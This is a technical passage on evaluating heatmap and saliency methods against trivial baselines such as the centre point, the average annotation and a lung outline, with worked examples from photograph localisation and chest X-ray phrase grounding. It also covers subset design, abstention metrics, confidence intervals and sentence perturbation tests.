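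"Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop" compared several ways of making heatmaps from an image classifier. Class activation mapping, or CAM, takes the classifier's score for a category at each position on its last grid of features, before the classifier averages the grid into one score. Excitation backprop, the method the paper introduced, starts at the output for a category and passes a signal back towards the image along connections with positive weights. The contrastive version also computes a map for "not elephant" and subtracts it from the map for "elephant", which removes what the two have in common. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the plain elephant map also highlighted the zebra, and the subtraction removed most of that highlighting.

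The table gives their results for the classifier GoogLeNet, along with corrected scores that use the centre point as the baseline and 100% as the ceiling.

| Map | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre point | 69.5% | 42.6% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
| CAM | 80.8% | 61.9% | 41.6% | 35.0% |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 48.3% |
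| CAM, corrected | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop, corrected | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

On VOC07, CAM loses 19 points on the difficult images and contrastive excitation backprop loses 13, but their corrected scores barely change, so most of the loss comes from the part of the score that the centre-point baseline also gets. Corrected scores on COCO are lower than on VOC07 even for the full set, so centring alone does not explain why maps do worse on COCO.

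Layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods in the comparison, scored 68.1% on VOC07 with an older classifier, and 41.3% on the difficult images. The 68.1% is slightly worse than always pointing at the centre, though it would look respectable without that baseline.

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, computed Grad-CAM maps, which combine a network's activations with gradients, at different depths of ResNet50. At most depths the maps scored below the centre point, which got 69.6% on all of VOC07 and 42.4% on the difficult images. At its best layer, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% and 82.3% respectively. The researchers attribute the low scores to Grad-CAM averaging the gradient over the whole image, which gives every position the same weights. If the features in an early layer respond to dogs and cats alike, the map cannot separate them.

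Rebuffi and colleagues also found evidence that a map can beat the centre point while largely ignoring the label. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they made one map for the category the classifier ranked most likely and another for the one it ranked least likely. With plain excitation backprop on VGG16, the two maps had a correlation close to 1 at every layer. On VOC07, the same method and architecture scored 77.5% overall and 57.8% on the difficult images, where it beat the centre point by 15 points. The VOC07 network had retrained final layers, so the two tests did not use exactly the same model. The centre point ignores the image as well as the label, so a map can beat it just by finding a prominent object.

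### Phrases and the size of the target

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their maps could be used to find the object that a phrase refers to. They used 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k Entities, where annotators had linked noun phrases in the captions to boxes. A separate program, MCG, proposed 500 segments per image, which they ranked using the phrase's heatmap. Their baseline kept MCG's own order, which ignores the phrase.

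| Order of the segments | First guess correct, all phrases | First guess correct, small targets |
|---|---|---|
| MCG alone | 10.7% | 7.7% |
| Gradient map | 24.3% | 7.6% |
| CAM | 21.7% | 6.5% |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 26.2% | 21.2% |

Over all phrases, the gradient map and CAM were right about twice as often as MCG alone, but they were no better than MCG for targets that covered less than a quarter of the image. Contrastive excitation backprop kept most of its accuracy on these smaller targets.

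Part of the explanation may lie in the formula that scored the segments:

$$f(R) = \frac{S_R}{A_R^{\gamma}}$$

where $S_R$ is the total heat inside segment $R$, $A_R$ is its area, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for size. Zhang and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ for each method and arrived at 0.5 or 0.75 for these three maps. On a flat map, the heat inside a segment is proportional to its area, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ the score is proportional to $\sqrt{A_R}$ and the largest segment always comes first. A flat map would therefore find many of the large targets through the formula alone. That makes it a useful baseline here, and probably a stricter one than MCG's order for large targets. In general, a baseline should go through every step that the model's maps go through, including any tuning.

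### A centred blob as a box

The centre is also a good guess when the task is to draw a box. In weakly supervised object localisation, researchers train a classifier on category labels alone and turn its heatmaps into boxes. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) compared six such methods with a centre Gaussian, a round blob that is brightest in the middle of the image.

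On ImageNet and CUB, a collection of bird photographs, they kept the pixels above a cut-off, drew the tightest box around the largest connected area, and counted the box as correct if its IoU with the target was at least 0.5. They used whichever cut-off gave the highest accuracy. For the Gaussian, this means finding the best single size for a centred box. A low enough cut-off gives the whole-image box, so the Gaussian can't score lower than that box on this metric. On OpenImages, which has object outlines, they used average precision over pixels.

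| Map | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre Gaussian | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| CAM, corrected | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Papers published after CAM (2016) reported large improvements over it. One raised accuracy on CUB from 49.4% to 62.3%, using a metric that also requires the right category. When Choe and colleagues gave all the methods the same data for tuning, the best of the five newer ones beat CAM by 0.2 points on average over the three datasets. They attribute much of the earlier progress to differences in how researchers chose cut-offs and other settings, sometimes using the test set's boxes.

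Tuning can therefore bring location information into a method that supposedly learns without it. Choe and colleagues tried 30 random settings for each method and chose the best using a small separate set of images with boxes. On CUB, 66% of the random settings did worse than the Gaussian baseline. They suspect that the classifiers rely only on parts of the bird because every CUB photograph contains a bird. A classifier trained only on chest X-rays likewise has no examples without lungs.

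They also trained a network directly on the boxes in the tuning set. It produces one foreground map per image and does not take the category as input, so it is label-blind. It scored 66.3 on ImageNet, 92.0 on CUB and 68.7 on OpenImages, better than CAM on all three. If a photograph contains one main object, a model can find it without being given its category. A high score on such images is therefore good evidence of localisation but little evidence of whether a map depends on the label.

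The centre baseline's score varies a lot between datasets. In *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022) built iNatLoc500, a collection of photographs of 500 animal species, and repeated the comparison with a metric that averages over three IoU thresholds. CAM scored slightly higher on CUB's bird photographs (63.0) than on iNatLoc500 (60.2), but the centre Gaussian scored much higher on CUB (56.8) than on iNatLoc500 (42.8). After correction, CAM's score is higher on iNatLoc500 (0.30) than on CUB (0.14).

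### The average annotation on chest X-rays

On chest X-rays, a centred blob falls between the lungs, so an average of the annotations is a better guess. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used such an average as their lower baseline in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained classifiers to detect pneumothorax in one set of 10,675 X-rays and pneumonia in another of 14,863, then compared eight kinds of saliency map with annotators' outlines of pneumothorax and boxes around pneumonia. The baseline for each condition was one fixed map, averaged from all the annotations in the training and validation sets. As an upper reference, they trained networks directly on the annotations.

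| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Average annotation | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on the annotations | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision. Only XRAI, a method that builds its map from whole regions of the image, significantly beat the average annotation. On pneumonia, the other seven methods scored below this baseline. On pneumothorax, four of the seven were significantly worse than the baseline and three did not differ significantly from it.

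XRAI's 0.519 on pneumonia is 87% of what the trained network achieved, which sounds close. Measured from the average annotation, XRAI covers only 41% of the distance to the network:

$$\frac{0.519 - 0.465}{0.596 - 0.465} = 0.41$$

The figure is 31% on pneumothorax, where its raw score is less than half as high. Most of the difference between the two raw scores comes from the baseline.

Arun and colleagues also tested maps from networks with random weights. On pneumonia, two of the methods, SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of integrated gradients, scored higher with random weights than with trained ones. XRAI scored higher with trained weights, but randomising the network changed its maps little. The maps before and after were more alike than maps of two different X-rays usually are. XRAI was the only method that beat the average annotation, but its maps probably depended more on the image's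 own edges and regions than on what the network had learned about disease.

These classifiers take no text, and each average covers a single condition. For a model that reads sentences, an average ignores the text only if it covers all targets, because choosing the right average for a condition requires reading the sentence. The per-condition averages are still a useful further comparison. A model could beat the overall average just by learning that effusions collect at the base of the lungs, but to beat the average for effusions it would have to find where the fluid is in a particular patient.

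### Training a model without the text

A fixed average cannot use the image. To find out how well a model can do from the image alone, researchers can train a full model on the annotations without the text. In *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) did this for a task in which a model receives a photograph, boxes around the objects in it and a phrase describing one of them, and has to choose the right box. They used Google-Ref, which has about 26,000 photographs and 104,000 annotations, and removed the phrases from both training and testing.

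| Model | Target is the first guess | Target is in the first two |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.4% | 40.3% |
| Image only | 41.1% | 73.1% |
| Full model | 70.5% | 92.6% |

The best full model identified the target on its first guess 70.5% of the time, 29 points ahead of the image-only model. When allowed two guesses, the image-only model found the target 73.1% of the time. The full model's corrected score is 0.63 with random choice as the baseline and 0.50 with the image-only model as the baseline.

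A model can often find the target from the image alone because Google-Ref includes an object only if the photograph contains several of the same type, so that the phrase has to distinguish between them. Of the 90 object categories, 43 were the target less than 1% of the times they appeared. If a photograph shows two suitcases, a backpack and a bench, the target is almost certainly a suitcase. A model that picks a suitcase will be right about half the time with one guess and almost every time with two. An image-only model would do about as well on sentences about one lung, because the lungs are also a pair.

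Cirik and colleagues then added a second small network, which used the phrase only to predict the type of object. With both networks, the target was among the first two guesses 84.2% of the time. When the researchers retrained the best full model on phrases with the words in random order, its first-guess accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 67.5%. The full model was far better than the image-only one, so it did use the text, but it seems to have relied mostly on which words were present.

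### GLoRIA trained on random sentences

McInerney and colleagues made a similar-looking baseline for X-rays. They retrained GLoRIA from scratch on MIMIC-CXR, once with each X-ray's true sentences and once with random sentences.

| Model | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| GLoRIA retrained on true sentences | 55.84% | 41.22% |
| GLoRIA retrained on random sentences | 38.88% | 30.55% |

The random-sentence model could not match sentences to X-rays: it chose the true sentence over a random one about 51% of the time. The model retrained on true sentences scored 17 AUROC points higher, so GLoRIA learned something from the true pairs that affected its maps. But it may only have learned to highlight the lungs for every sentence, which would raise the score without making the map depend on the text.

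An AUROC of 38.88% is well below the 50% of a flat map, so the maps must have put more weight outside the target regions than inside them. The likely reason is that, as described earlier, models that fail tend to highlight the edges and corners of the image. In the 100-unit example, suppose a map marks 10 units at the edge and leaves everything else at zero. For a sentence about both lungs, every target unit scores below those 10 and ties with the other 40 background units. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 20/50 = 0.40.

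This makes the random-sentence model a weak baseline, because reversing its maps, so that the darkest pixels become the brightest, would raise its score. Reversing a map turns an AUROC of $x$ into $1 - x$, which here gives 61.12%. The model learned nothing about which sentence belongs to which X-ray, yet its reversed maps would score 5 points higher than those of the model retrained on true sentences. Of the other GLoRIA variants that McInerney and colleagues retrained, only two scored higher than 61.12%. One had random words hidden during training (61.44%), and the other learned from 30 examples with boxes (63.90%).

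The random-sentence model also differs from Cirik's image-only model, which was still trained on the correct boxes and so could learn where targets usually are. GLoRIA learns only from the pairing of X-rays and sentences, and random sentences remove that signal without supplying a location prior. For the variant that learned from 30 boxes, a closer equivalent would be a model trained on the same boxes with the sentences shuffled among them. It would learn the usual locations but not which sentence goes with which region.

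A lung outline would be a stricter baseline than the random-sentence model because it includes the location prior which that model lacks. McInerney and colleagues' results for UNITER suggest how much anatomical information can raise scores. UNITER receives the boxes of the anatomical regions as input and can place its attention only inside them. It scored 84.92% on AUROC and 68.57% on average precision, far more than any version of GLoRIA. McInerney and colleagues warn that the boxes inflate these scores and make them unsuitable for comparison. UNITER also reads the sentence, so it is not a text-blind baseline, but a lung outline would share part of its advantage from anatomical information.

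A lung outline would do especially well on negative findings, because their boxes in Chest ImaGenome often include both whole lungs. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) removes every box from negative and normal sentences before training. The correct output for these sentences is then to highlight nothing, so a lung outline gets no credit for them.

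## Building subsets from report annotations

A lung outline scores well on a full test set largely because of sentences such as "No effusion is present". McInerney and colleagues explain that the boxes for such sentences usually cover both lungs, because a radiologist has to find nothing wrong in either lung to write them. They therefore rescored the same maps on three subsets of sentences for which the lungs should be a less reliable guess: Abnormal, One Lung and Most Diverse Report Bounding Boxes (MDRB).

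### How to select the sentences

All three rules use the labels in Chest ImaGenome. Besides linking each sentence to anatomical locations, Wu and colleagues labelled each condition it mentions "yes" if the sentence affirms it or "no" if the sentence denies it.

The Abnormal subset keeps a sentence if it mentions at least one condition in a positive context, meaning that the radiologist believes the patient has it. For example, it includes "Small left pleural effusion" but not "No effusion". Selecting every sentence with a "yes" label would wrongly include normal findings, because Wu and colleagues also label those "yes". In their sample record, "Right lung is clear without pneumothorax" has a "no" for pneumothorax but a "yes" for normal.

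The One Lung subset contains the sentences whose boxes include the whole-lung box for exactly one lung.

The MDRB subset depends on the other sentences in the same report. It takes three steps:

1. Take the target regions $T_1, \dots, T_n$ of the report's $n$ sentences.
2. Compute the IoU of every pair and average them:

$$\text{mean IoU} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{IoU}(T_i, T_j)$$

3. Rank the reports by this mean and keep the 10% of test cases whose reports have the lowest values.

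A report with one sentence has no pairs, so the simplest rule is to leave it out. Short reports probably fall in the lowest tenth more often, because the mean for a two-sentence report rests on a single pair and can easily be 0, while a report with eight sentences has 28 pairs, some of which will nearly always overlap. The 10% cut-off is also relative. In a dataset where most reports describe normal lungs, the lowest tenth may still contain a lot of overlap, so it helps to publish the IoU at the cut-off.

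### A report with four sentences

This example uses the 100-unit image again, with 25 units in each lung and the heart covering 10 of the 50 background units. (On a real X-ray, the box around the heart overlaps the lung boxes.) An invented report on this image has four sentences. The costophrenic angle in the table is the corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, and small effusions collect there.

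| Sentence | Boxes | Target | Abnormal | One Lung | MDRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No pneumothorax." | Left lung, right lung | 50 units | No | No | Yes |
| "Small left pleural effusion." | Left lung, left costophrenic angle | 25 units | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The heart is enlarged." | Heart | 10 units | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Opacity in the right upper lung." | Right lung, right upper lung zone | 25 units | Yes | Yes | Yes |

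The four sentences make six pairs. The both-lung target shares 25 units with each single lung and covers 50 units together with it, so those two pairs have an IoU of 0.5. The left and right lungs share nothing, and the heart shares nothing with any of the other targets, so the remaining four pairs have an IoU of 0. The mean is

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0}{6} = 0.17$$

If all four sentences had been like "The lungs are clear" and "No effusion", every target would cover both lungs and the mean would be 1. For the last column of the table, we assume that 0.17 falls in the lowest tenth.

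This difference limits what a text-blind map can score. On the report with four both-lung targets, the lung outline has an AUROC of 1 for every sentence. On the mixed report, it scores 1 for "No pneumothorax" and 0.83 for each one-lung sentence. It scores only 20/90 = 0.22 for the heart sentence, because the 10 target units tie with the other 40 units outside the lungs and score lower than all 50 lung units. Its mean across the mixed report's sentences is 0.72.

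A better text-blind map ranks the heart first, then the lungs, then the rest, following the weights given earlier for the best fixed map. It scores 1 for the heart, 0.8 for the two lungs together and 0.7 for each single lung, so its mean is 0.80. No map that stays the same for all four sentences can score higher on this report, even if its maker knows where all the targets are. A model that reads the sentences can score 1.

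### Shortcuts that remain

The Abnormal subset removes sentences that are given boxes for both lungs by default because they report nothing wrong. It keeps positive findings on both sides, such as "Mild bibasilar atelectasis", for which an outline of both lungs is still a good answer. McInerney and colleagues also list a sentence about a bulging mediastinum, the space between the lungs. Its only boxes are the two lungs, because it also mentions low lung volumes. Wu and colleagues class low lung volumes as a remark on image quality, together with rotation and artefacts, so they arguably shouldn't count as a condition.

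The One Lung subset removes the both-lung targets. In the 100-unit example, this limits the outline to an AUROC of 0.83 and an average precision of 0.5. The subset can still include sentences that report no abnormality, such as "Right lung is clear without pneumothorax", if the sentence's only whole-lung box is the right one.

On both subsets, a model can still score well by using the image alone. Suppose the only abnormality on an X-ray is an effusion on the left, and the report describes it. A model that highlights whatever looks abnormal will mark the left side without using the report, and it will score as well as a model that uses it. Beating the outline doesn't rule this out, just as beating the centre point doesn't rule it out for photographs.

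MDRB makes this shortcut harder to use, because the sentences of one report all refer to the same X-ray but have different targets. A text-blind map has to compromise between them. How much the compromise costs depends on the metric and on the size of the targets. If two sentences have separate targets that each cover a fraction $a$ of the image, a map that marks both targets for both sentences scores

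$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 - 1.5a}{1 - a}, \qquad \text{AP} = 0.5$$

The AUROC is 0.83 for two lungs with $a = 0.25$ and 0.97 for two small findings with $a = 0.05$. A text-blind abnormality detector could therefore get a nearly perfect AUROC on a report with very diverse targets, and only its average precision would show that half of each map is wrong.

MDRB also keeps many negative findings. A report that contains only "The lungs are clear" and "Heart size is normal" has a mean IoU of 0 if the boxes don't overlap, so it enters the subset even though it describes no abnormality. These sentences are still useful, because a lung outline fails on the heart sentence. In the four-sentence report, though, "No pneumothorax" enters only because of the other sentences in the report.

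Elsewhere in their appendix, McInerney and colleagues say they want sentences whose regions overlap little with those of the other sentences. A rule that followed this description would average each sentence's IoU with the others. The averages are 0.33 for "No pneumothorax", 0.17 for each of the one-lung sentences and 0 for the heart, so the rule would drop "No pneumothorax" first. Ranking sentences this way seems closer to the purpose than ranking whole reports.

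In the table, two of the four sentences are in all three subsets, so a model that fails on those two will do worse on all of them. This should not count as three separate findings. It is cleaner to report combinations, such as abnormal sentences with one lung box and abnormal sentences without one.

### Where the boxes and the words disagree

The One Lung rule depends only on the boxes, so a sentence can qualify without containing "left" or "right". For example, "Opacity in the middle lobe" refers to the right lung, because the left lung has no middle lobe.

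A harder case is a sentence that depends on the one before it, such as "The effusion has increased". *Chest ImaGenome Dataset* (Wu, Agu and colleagues, 2021), the documentation published with the files, explains that the annotators saw all the sentences of a report in their original order, because a location can carry over from one sentence to the next. They could therefore link this sentence to the left lung if an earlier one placed the effusion there. A model that receives only this sentence has no information about the side, so if it highlights the right lung, the fault lies in the test. Before drawing conclusions about left and right, a researcher should separate the sentences that name a side from those that don't.

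The rule also misses sentences that would be ideal for One Lung. In an example from McInerney and colleagues, "Small left pleural effusion with atelectasis" names a side, but its only box is around the left costophrenic angle. The rule excludes the sentence because it has no whole-lung box. A broader rule could accept any sentence whose boxes all lie on the same side of the chest.

The safest source for these subsets is the part of Chest ImaGenome that clinicians checked. In the automatic labels, 93.2% of the links between a location and a finding were correct at the sentence level, but most of the errors concern the side, and One Lung selects the sentences for which the side matters most. Wu and colleagues also supply a list of all images from the checked patients, so that anyone training a model can leave them out.

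Checking doesn't remove the oversized boxes described earlier. In one of McInerney and colleagues' examples, the sentence "Blunting of the left costophrenic angle suggests small effusion" has a small box at the angle and a large one around the left lung. The finding is mostly at the small box. After training on 30 examples with boxes, GLoRIA highlighted almost all of the large box and almost none of the small one. Training on the labels had led it to miss the finding, and this raised its overlap score.

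Deleting the whole-lung box when a smaller box exists on the same side helps, but it has to happen after the selection. Deleting it first removes the boxes that put the effusion and the opacity in the four-sentence report into One Lung, which leaves the subset empty. Suppose the costophrenic angle covers 5 units and the right upper zone 10. After the deletion, the outline's average precision falls from 0.5 to 0.1 on the effusion sentence and from 0.5 to 0.2 on the opacity sentence. The report's mean IoU falls from 0.17 to 0.05, so MDRB could contain different reports if the ranking used the smaller boxes.

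Boxes around findings are also an imperfect standard. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), two radiologists reviewed 120 boxes. One judged that only 58 covered the finding's primary location, and the other judged that 47 did.

### Smaller targets and fewer patients

Average precision can be lower on a subset just because the targets are smaller, so a drop doesn't by itself show that the subset has exposed an inflated score. A flat map's average precision equals the coverage, so it falls from 0.5 when the target is both lungs to 0.25 when it is one. The targets in One Lung are about half the size of a both-lung target, and McInerney and colleagues note that the boxes in MDRB also tend to be small.

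A researcher can deal with this by matching each sentence in the subset to one outside it with nearly the same coverage, then comparing the two groups. This is difficult for One Lung, because a both-lung target is always about twice as large. The matches would have to come from the heart or other regions, so the two groups would also differ in anatomy. Printing the mean coverage beside each score, along with the scores of a flat map and a lung outline on the same sentences, is usually simpler. If the model loses 13 points on a subset and the outline loses 50, the model has improved relative to the outline.

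The subsets are also small. Wu and colleagues' checked labels cover 3,042 sentences from the first examinations of 500 patients, about six per patient. A tenth of these would be about 300 sentences. Because MDRB takes whole reports, they would come from only about 50 patients, or somewhat more if most of the reports are short. Sentences in the same report describe the same X-ray, so a model that does badly on an unusual X-ray will probably do badly on several sentences.

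This makes the sample less informative than it looks. Suppose each patient contributes six sentences, and the scores of two sentences from the same patient have a correlation of 0.3. Then 300 sentences are worth

$$\frac{300}{1 + (6 - 1) \times 0.3} = 120$$

independent ones. If the AUROC varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.036. Someone who treated the 300 sentences as independent would report ±0.023.

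In practice nobody needs to know the correlation, because resampling by patient accounts for it. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical decisions based on patients' records, sets out the procedure, known as a patient-clustered bootstrap. For a subset of sentences it works as follows:

1. Draw as many patients as the subset contains, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
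2. Keep all the sentences of every patient drawn, and count them twice if the patient was drawn twice.
3. Compute the mean score over these sentences.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

A model can be compared with a baseline by computing the difference between their scores in each draw and taking the range of the differences. Each draw should sample patients rather than reports, because the checked images include two examinations of each of the 500 patients.

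The percentile interval is the middle range of the resampled means. The "basic" bootstrap reflects that range around the original estimate. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large comparison of confidence interval methods, found that the basic bootstrap was almost always the least reliable. It also found that bootstrap methods run quickly, so computing time is no reason to leave the interval out. Yet *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) found a confidence interval in only one (0.5%) of the medical imaging papers it reviewed.

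### What to do with the negative findings

The Abnormal subset excludes negative findings, which are common. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* describes a cleaned version of Chest ImaGenome in which 64% of the sentences have no region to highlight. Researchers can drop these sentences, score them over the region the radiologist inspected, or score whether the model abstains by highlighting nothing.

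Dropping sentences that describe no abnormality is easy and makes the remaining score more meaningful. It also removes some patients completely, because the reports for 21.8% of the training images in McInerney and colleagues' data have no abnormal sentence. More seriously, a test that contains only findings that are present can't reveal whether a model always highlights something. The same problem affects tests of models that answer questions about X-rays. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* points out that a system that always answers "Yes" can score higher than a radiologist on such a test. When a finding was absent, the models that did use the image still answered "Yes" in 40% to 49% of cases.

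With the original Chest ImaGenome boxes, maps are scored against the inspected region. This is defensible, but it makes a lung outline the perfect answer for a sentence such as "No pneumothorax". Some negative findings work better because their targets are more specific. The target for "Heart size is normal" is the heart, and the boxes for a sentence that rules out an effusion can include the costophrenic angles. With the whole-lung boxes deleted, these sentences would test whether a map highlights where a radiologist would look for the particular condition. Their scores should be reported separately from those for positive findings, which test whether a map highlights the disease itself.

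Scoring abstention needs a model that can decline to highlight anything, which an ordinary softmax map can't do.

### The "No Attn" token

McInerney and colleagues' variant of GLoRIA with one extra vector can decline. They call this vector the "No Attn" token, and it is the same for every X-ray. If $v_0$ is this vector, its weight for word $i$ is

$$a_{i0} = \frac{\exp(t_i \cdot v_0 / \tau)}{\exp(t_i \cdot v_0 / \tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(t_i \cdot v_k / \tau)}$$

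and the regions of the image share the remaining $1 - a_{i0}$. In the earlier example with dot products of 2, 1 and 0, a token with a dot product of 3 takes 0.64, and the regions' weights fall from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

The token leaves the order of the regions and the ratios between their weights unchanged, so for a single word it changes neither AUROC nor average precision, unless training with the token has also changed the other vectors. For a whole sentence it can change them, because the map is an average over words. In "Small right pleural effusion is stable", the word "is" could put nearly all its weight on the token, and "right" would then account for more of what remains on the image. But a score that depends only on the order of the pixels gives the model no credit for abstaining, so a map with 99% of its weight on the token gets the same AUROC as one with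 the same pattern at full strength.

The token's weight does give some indication of whether there is anything to highlight. McInerney and colleagues report a correlation of −0.47 between this weight and whether an image contains an abnormality, so the weight tends to be higher when there is no abnormality. The weight also correlates negatively with IoU at 10% (−0.30), so the map tends to be worse when the weight is high. They suggest using the weight to decide when to show no heatmap.

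A correlation of −0.47 accounts for about 22% of the variance ($0.47^2$), which is too little for the weight to act as a reliable switch. The correlation also doesn't show whether the weight depends on the sentence, because a model that ignores the text could produce it by giving the token more weight on every normal X-ray. Comparing sentences from the report of one abnormal X-ray would test this. In the four-sentence report, the weight should be high for "No pneumothorax" and low for "Small left pleural effusion".

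Newer models for photographs separate the two decisions more fully. SAM 3, which outlines objects that match a noun phrase, has a presence token. *TAG* (2026) describes this token as a learned vector from which the model computes a separate score for whether the object appears in the image. The "No Attn" token instead competes with the regions for the same weight.

A separate presence score introduces errors of its own. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that part of the model correctly locates things such as camouflaged objects and edges, but a low presence score suppresses the result. Someone who saw only the final output would conclude that the model could not locate them. A test should therefore score the map separately from the decision to show it.

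### Phrases that have no region

*Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (December 2025) defines a task in which a phrase may have no region, one region or several, so a model can abstain. Earlier methods mostly returned exactly one box per phrase.

The paper introduces MedGrounder, a model that proposes five boxes for each phrase, each with a confidence score. It discards boxes with confidence below 0.8 and abstains if none remain. In training, the model learns to give all five boxes low confidence when a phrase has no region.

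Two of the paper's metrics cover phrases without a region. Negative accuracy is the share of these phrases for which the model draws no box:

$$\text{N-Acc} = \frac{\text{phrases without a region, no box drawn}}{\text{all phrases without a region}}$$

The other metric, P@F1=1, covers all phrases and is stricter. A phrase counts as correct only if the predicted boxes match the annotated ones one to one, each with an IoU of at least 0.5. A phrase with no annotated region counts as correct only if the model predicts no boxes.

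The table gives results for the 2,112 test phrases of PadChest-GR, the Spanish collection with boxes for positive findings. Of these phrases, 874 have no region. TransVG is a one-box method, and MAIRA-2 is a Microsoft model that writes reports with boxes. The first row is a trivial baseline that never draws a box. Its scores are calculated from the number of phrases with and without a region.

| Model | No region (N-Acc) | One region | Several regions | All phrases (P@F1=1) |
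|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 100% | 0% | 0% | 41.4% |
| TransVG | 0% | 54.4% | 0% | 25.3% |
| MAIRA-2, report mode | 91.0% | 45.8% | 14.9% | 60.7% |
| MedGrounder | 89.7% | 47.6% | 24.5% | 62.2% |

TransVG is the best of these at phrases with one region, but over all phrases it does worse than a model that never draws a box. Of MedGrounder's 62.2%, 37 points come from phrases without a region, 22 from phrases with one and 3 from phrases with several. Its corrected score, measured from the always-abstain baseline, is 0.36. Its lead of 1.5 points over MAIRA-2 is uncertain. The paper reports a spread of 0.7 points over five training runs, which doesn't include the variation from the choice of test patients. With 2,112 phrases, that variation is about 2 points either way for each model, even before allowing for several phrases per patient. A paired comparison of the two models could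 be more precise.

A trained model can end up close to the always-abstain baseline. When the researchers trained the model on either of two small sets of expert boxes, without any earlier training on X-rays, it abstained on 99.8% or 99.9% of the phrases without a region and got 41.3% of all phrases right. It had learned almost nothing about where findings are, scoring 1.5 or 2.9 out of 100 even on a looser measure that only requires the centre of each box to lie in the right region.

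*GREx* (2026), a benchmark with the same kind of task for photographs, pairs negative accuracy with a measure that catches this failure. Target accuracy is the share of phrases with a region for which the model draws something, whether or not it is in the right place:

$$\text{T-Acc} = \frac{\text{phrases with a region, something drawn}}{\text{all phrases with a region}}$$

A model that always abstains has a negative accuracy of 100% and a target accuracy of 0%, and a model that always draws a box has the reverse. Both average 50%, which makes the mean a convenient single figure. MedGrounder's paper doesn't report target accuracy, so its results don't show how many errors on phrases with a region were missing boxes rather than misplaced ones.

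The choice of boxes for negative findings also affects what a model learns. MedGrounder had a negative accuracy of 0% on PadChest-GR after training on the original Chest ImaGenome boxes, as expected given that those data had boxes around both lungs for sentences like "No effusion". The researchers removed the boxes from normal and negative sentences and had a language model choose the most specific regions for the rest, which cut the number of boxes from 2.4 million to about 427,000. A model trained on the cleaned boxes had a negative accuracy of 86.5%.

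The cleaning also introduces errors. One of the paper's examples is a sentence that reports no definite acute process but mentions extensive chronic changes at the base of both lungs. The cleaning removes all six of its boxes, including those for the two lower lung zones, where the chronic changes should be visible. A model trained on this example learns to ignore a real finding because the sentence begins with "No".

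PadChest-GR has a related problem, in that about a fifth of the phrases without a region describe something that is present. Coelho de Castro and colleagues count 3,422 negative sentences among about 10,460, or 33%, but 41% of the phrases in the grounding test have no region. The difference comes from positive findings without a box, which make up 11.7% of the positive sentences. Many of these are diffuse or general findings, such as over-inflated lungs, for which a box would add little information. A model that highlights both lungs for over-inflation therefore loses a point for a reasonable answer.

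A model can also achieve high negative accuracy by ignoring the image, which is the reverse of text-blindness. Most PadChest-GR reports with a negative sentence have exactly one, typically a version of "no other significant findings", and a model can learn to abstain on this phrase without using the X-ray. *GREx* had the same problem with photographs. Annotators asked to write a phrase without a target often wrote something like "dog" for a picture with no dogs. *GREx* then required the phrase to relate to the picture, so "the kid in blue" is allowed if the picture shows children but none wears blue.

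An equivalent for chest X-rays would be a positive sentence that is false for the patient, such as "Small left pleural effusion" for an X-ray with an effusion only on the right. The sentence doesn't contain the word "no", so the model has to use both the sentence and the image to know that it should highlight nothing.

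## Changing the sentence to see whether the map moves

Replacing "right" with "left" in a true sentence makes it false and tests whether the map depends on the sentence, which a subset alone can't do. GLoRIA's AUROC was 65.48% on the One Lung subset, compared with 69.07% on all sentences. The lower score suggests that the One Lung sentences are harder. But a model could get 65.48% by using the text poorly or not at all, and an abnormality detector that doesn't use the text might score even higher.

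A perturbation is a deliberate change to the sentence or the target region. The basic test keeps the X-ray and the original target, changes the sentence and measures the difference in score:

$$\Delta = S(\text{map for the changed sentence}) - S(\text{map for the original sentence})$$

where $S$ is any overlap score and both maps are scored against the original target. If the new sentence refers to somewhere else and the map follows it, $\Delta$ should be well below zero. A text-blind model produces the same map twice, so its $\Delta$ is exactly zero, however high its original score.

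For the 100-unit image and a sentence about the left lung, the lung outline has an AUROC of 0.83 both before and after the swap. A perfect map marks only the left lung before the swap, which gives an AUROC of 1, and only the right lung after it. The target units, which are still those of the left lung, then score below the 25 units of the right lung and tie with the 50 background units, so the AUROC falls to 625 / 1,875 = 0.33.

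### Matching each change to a subset

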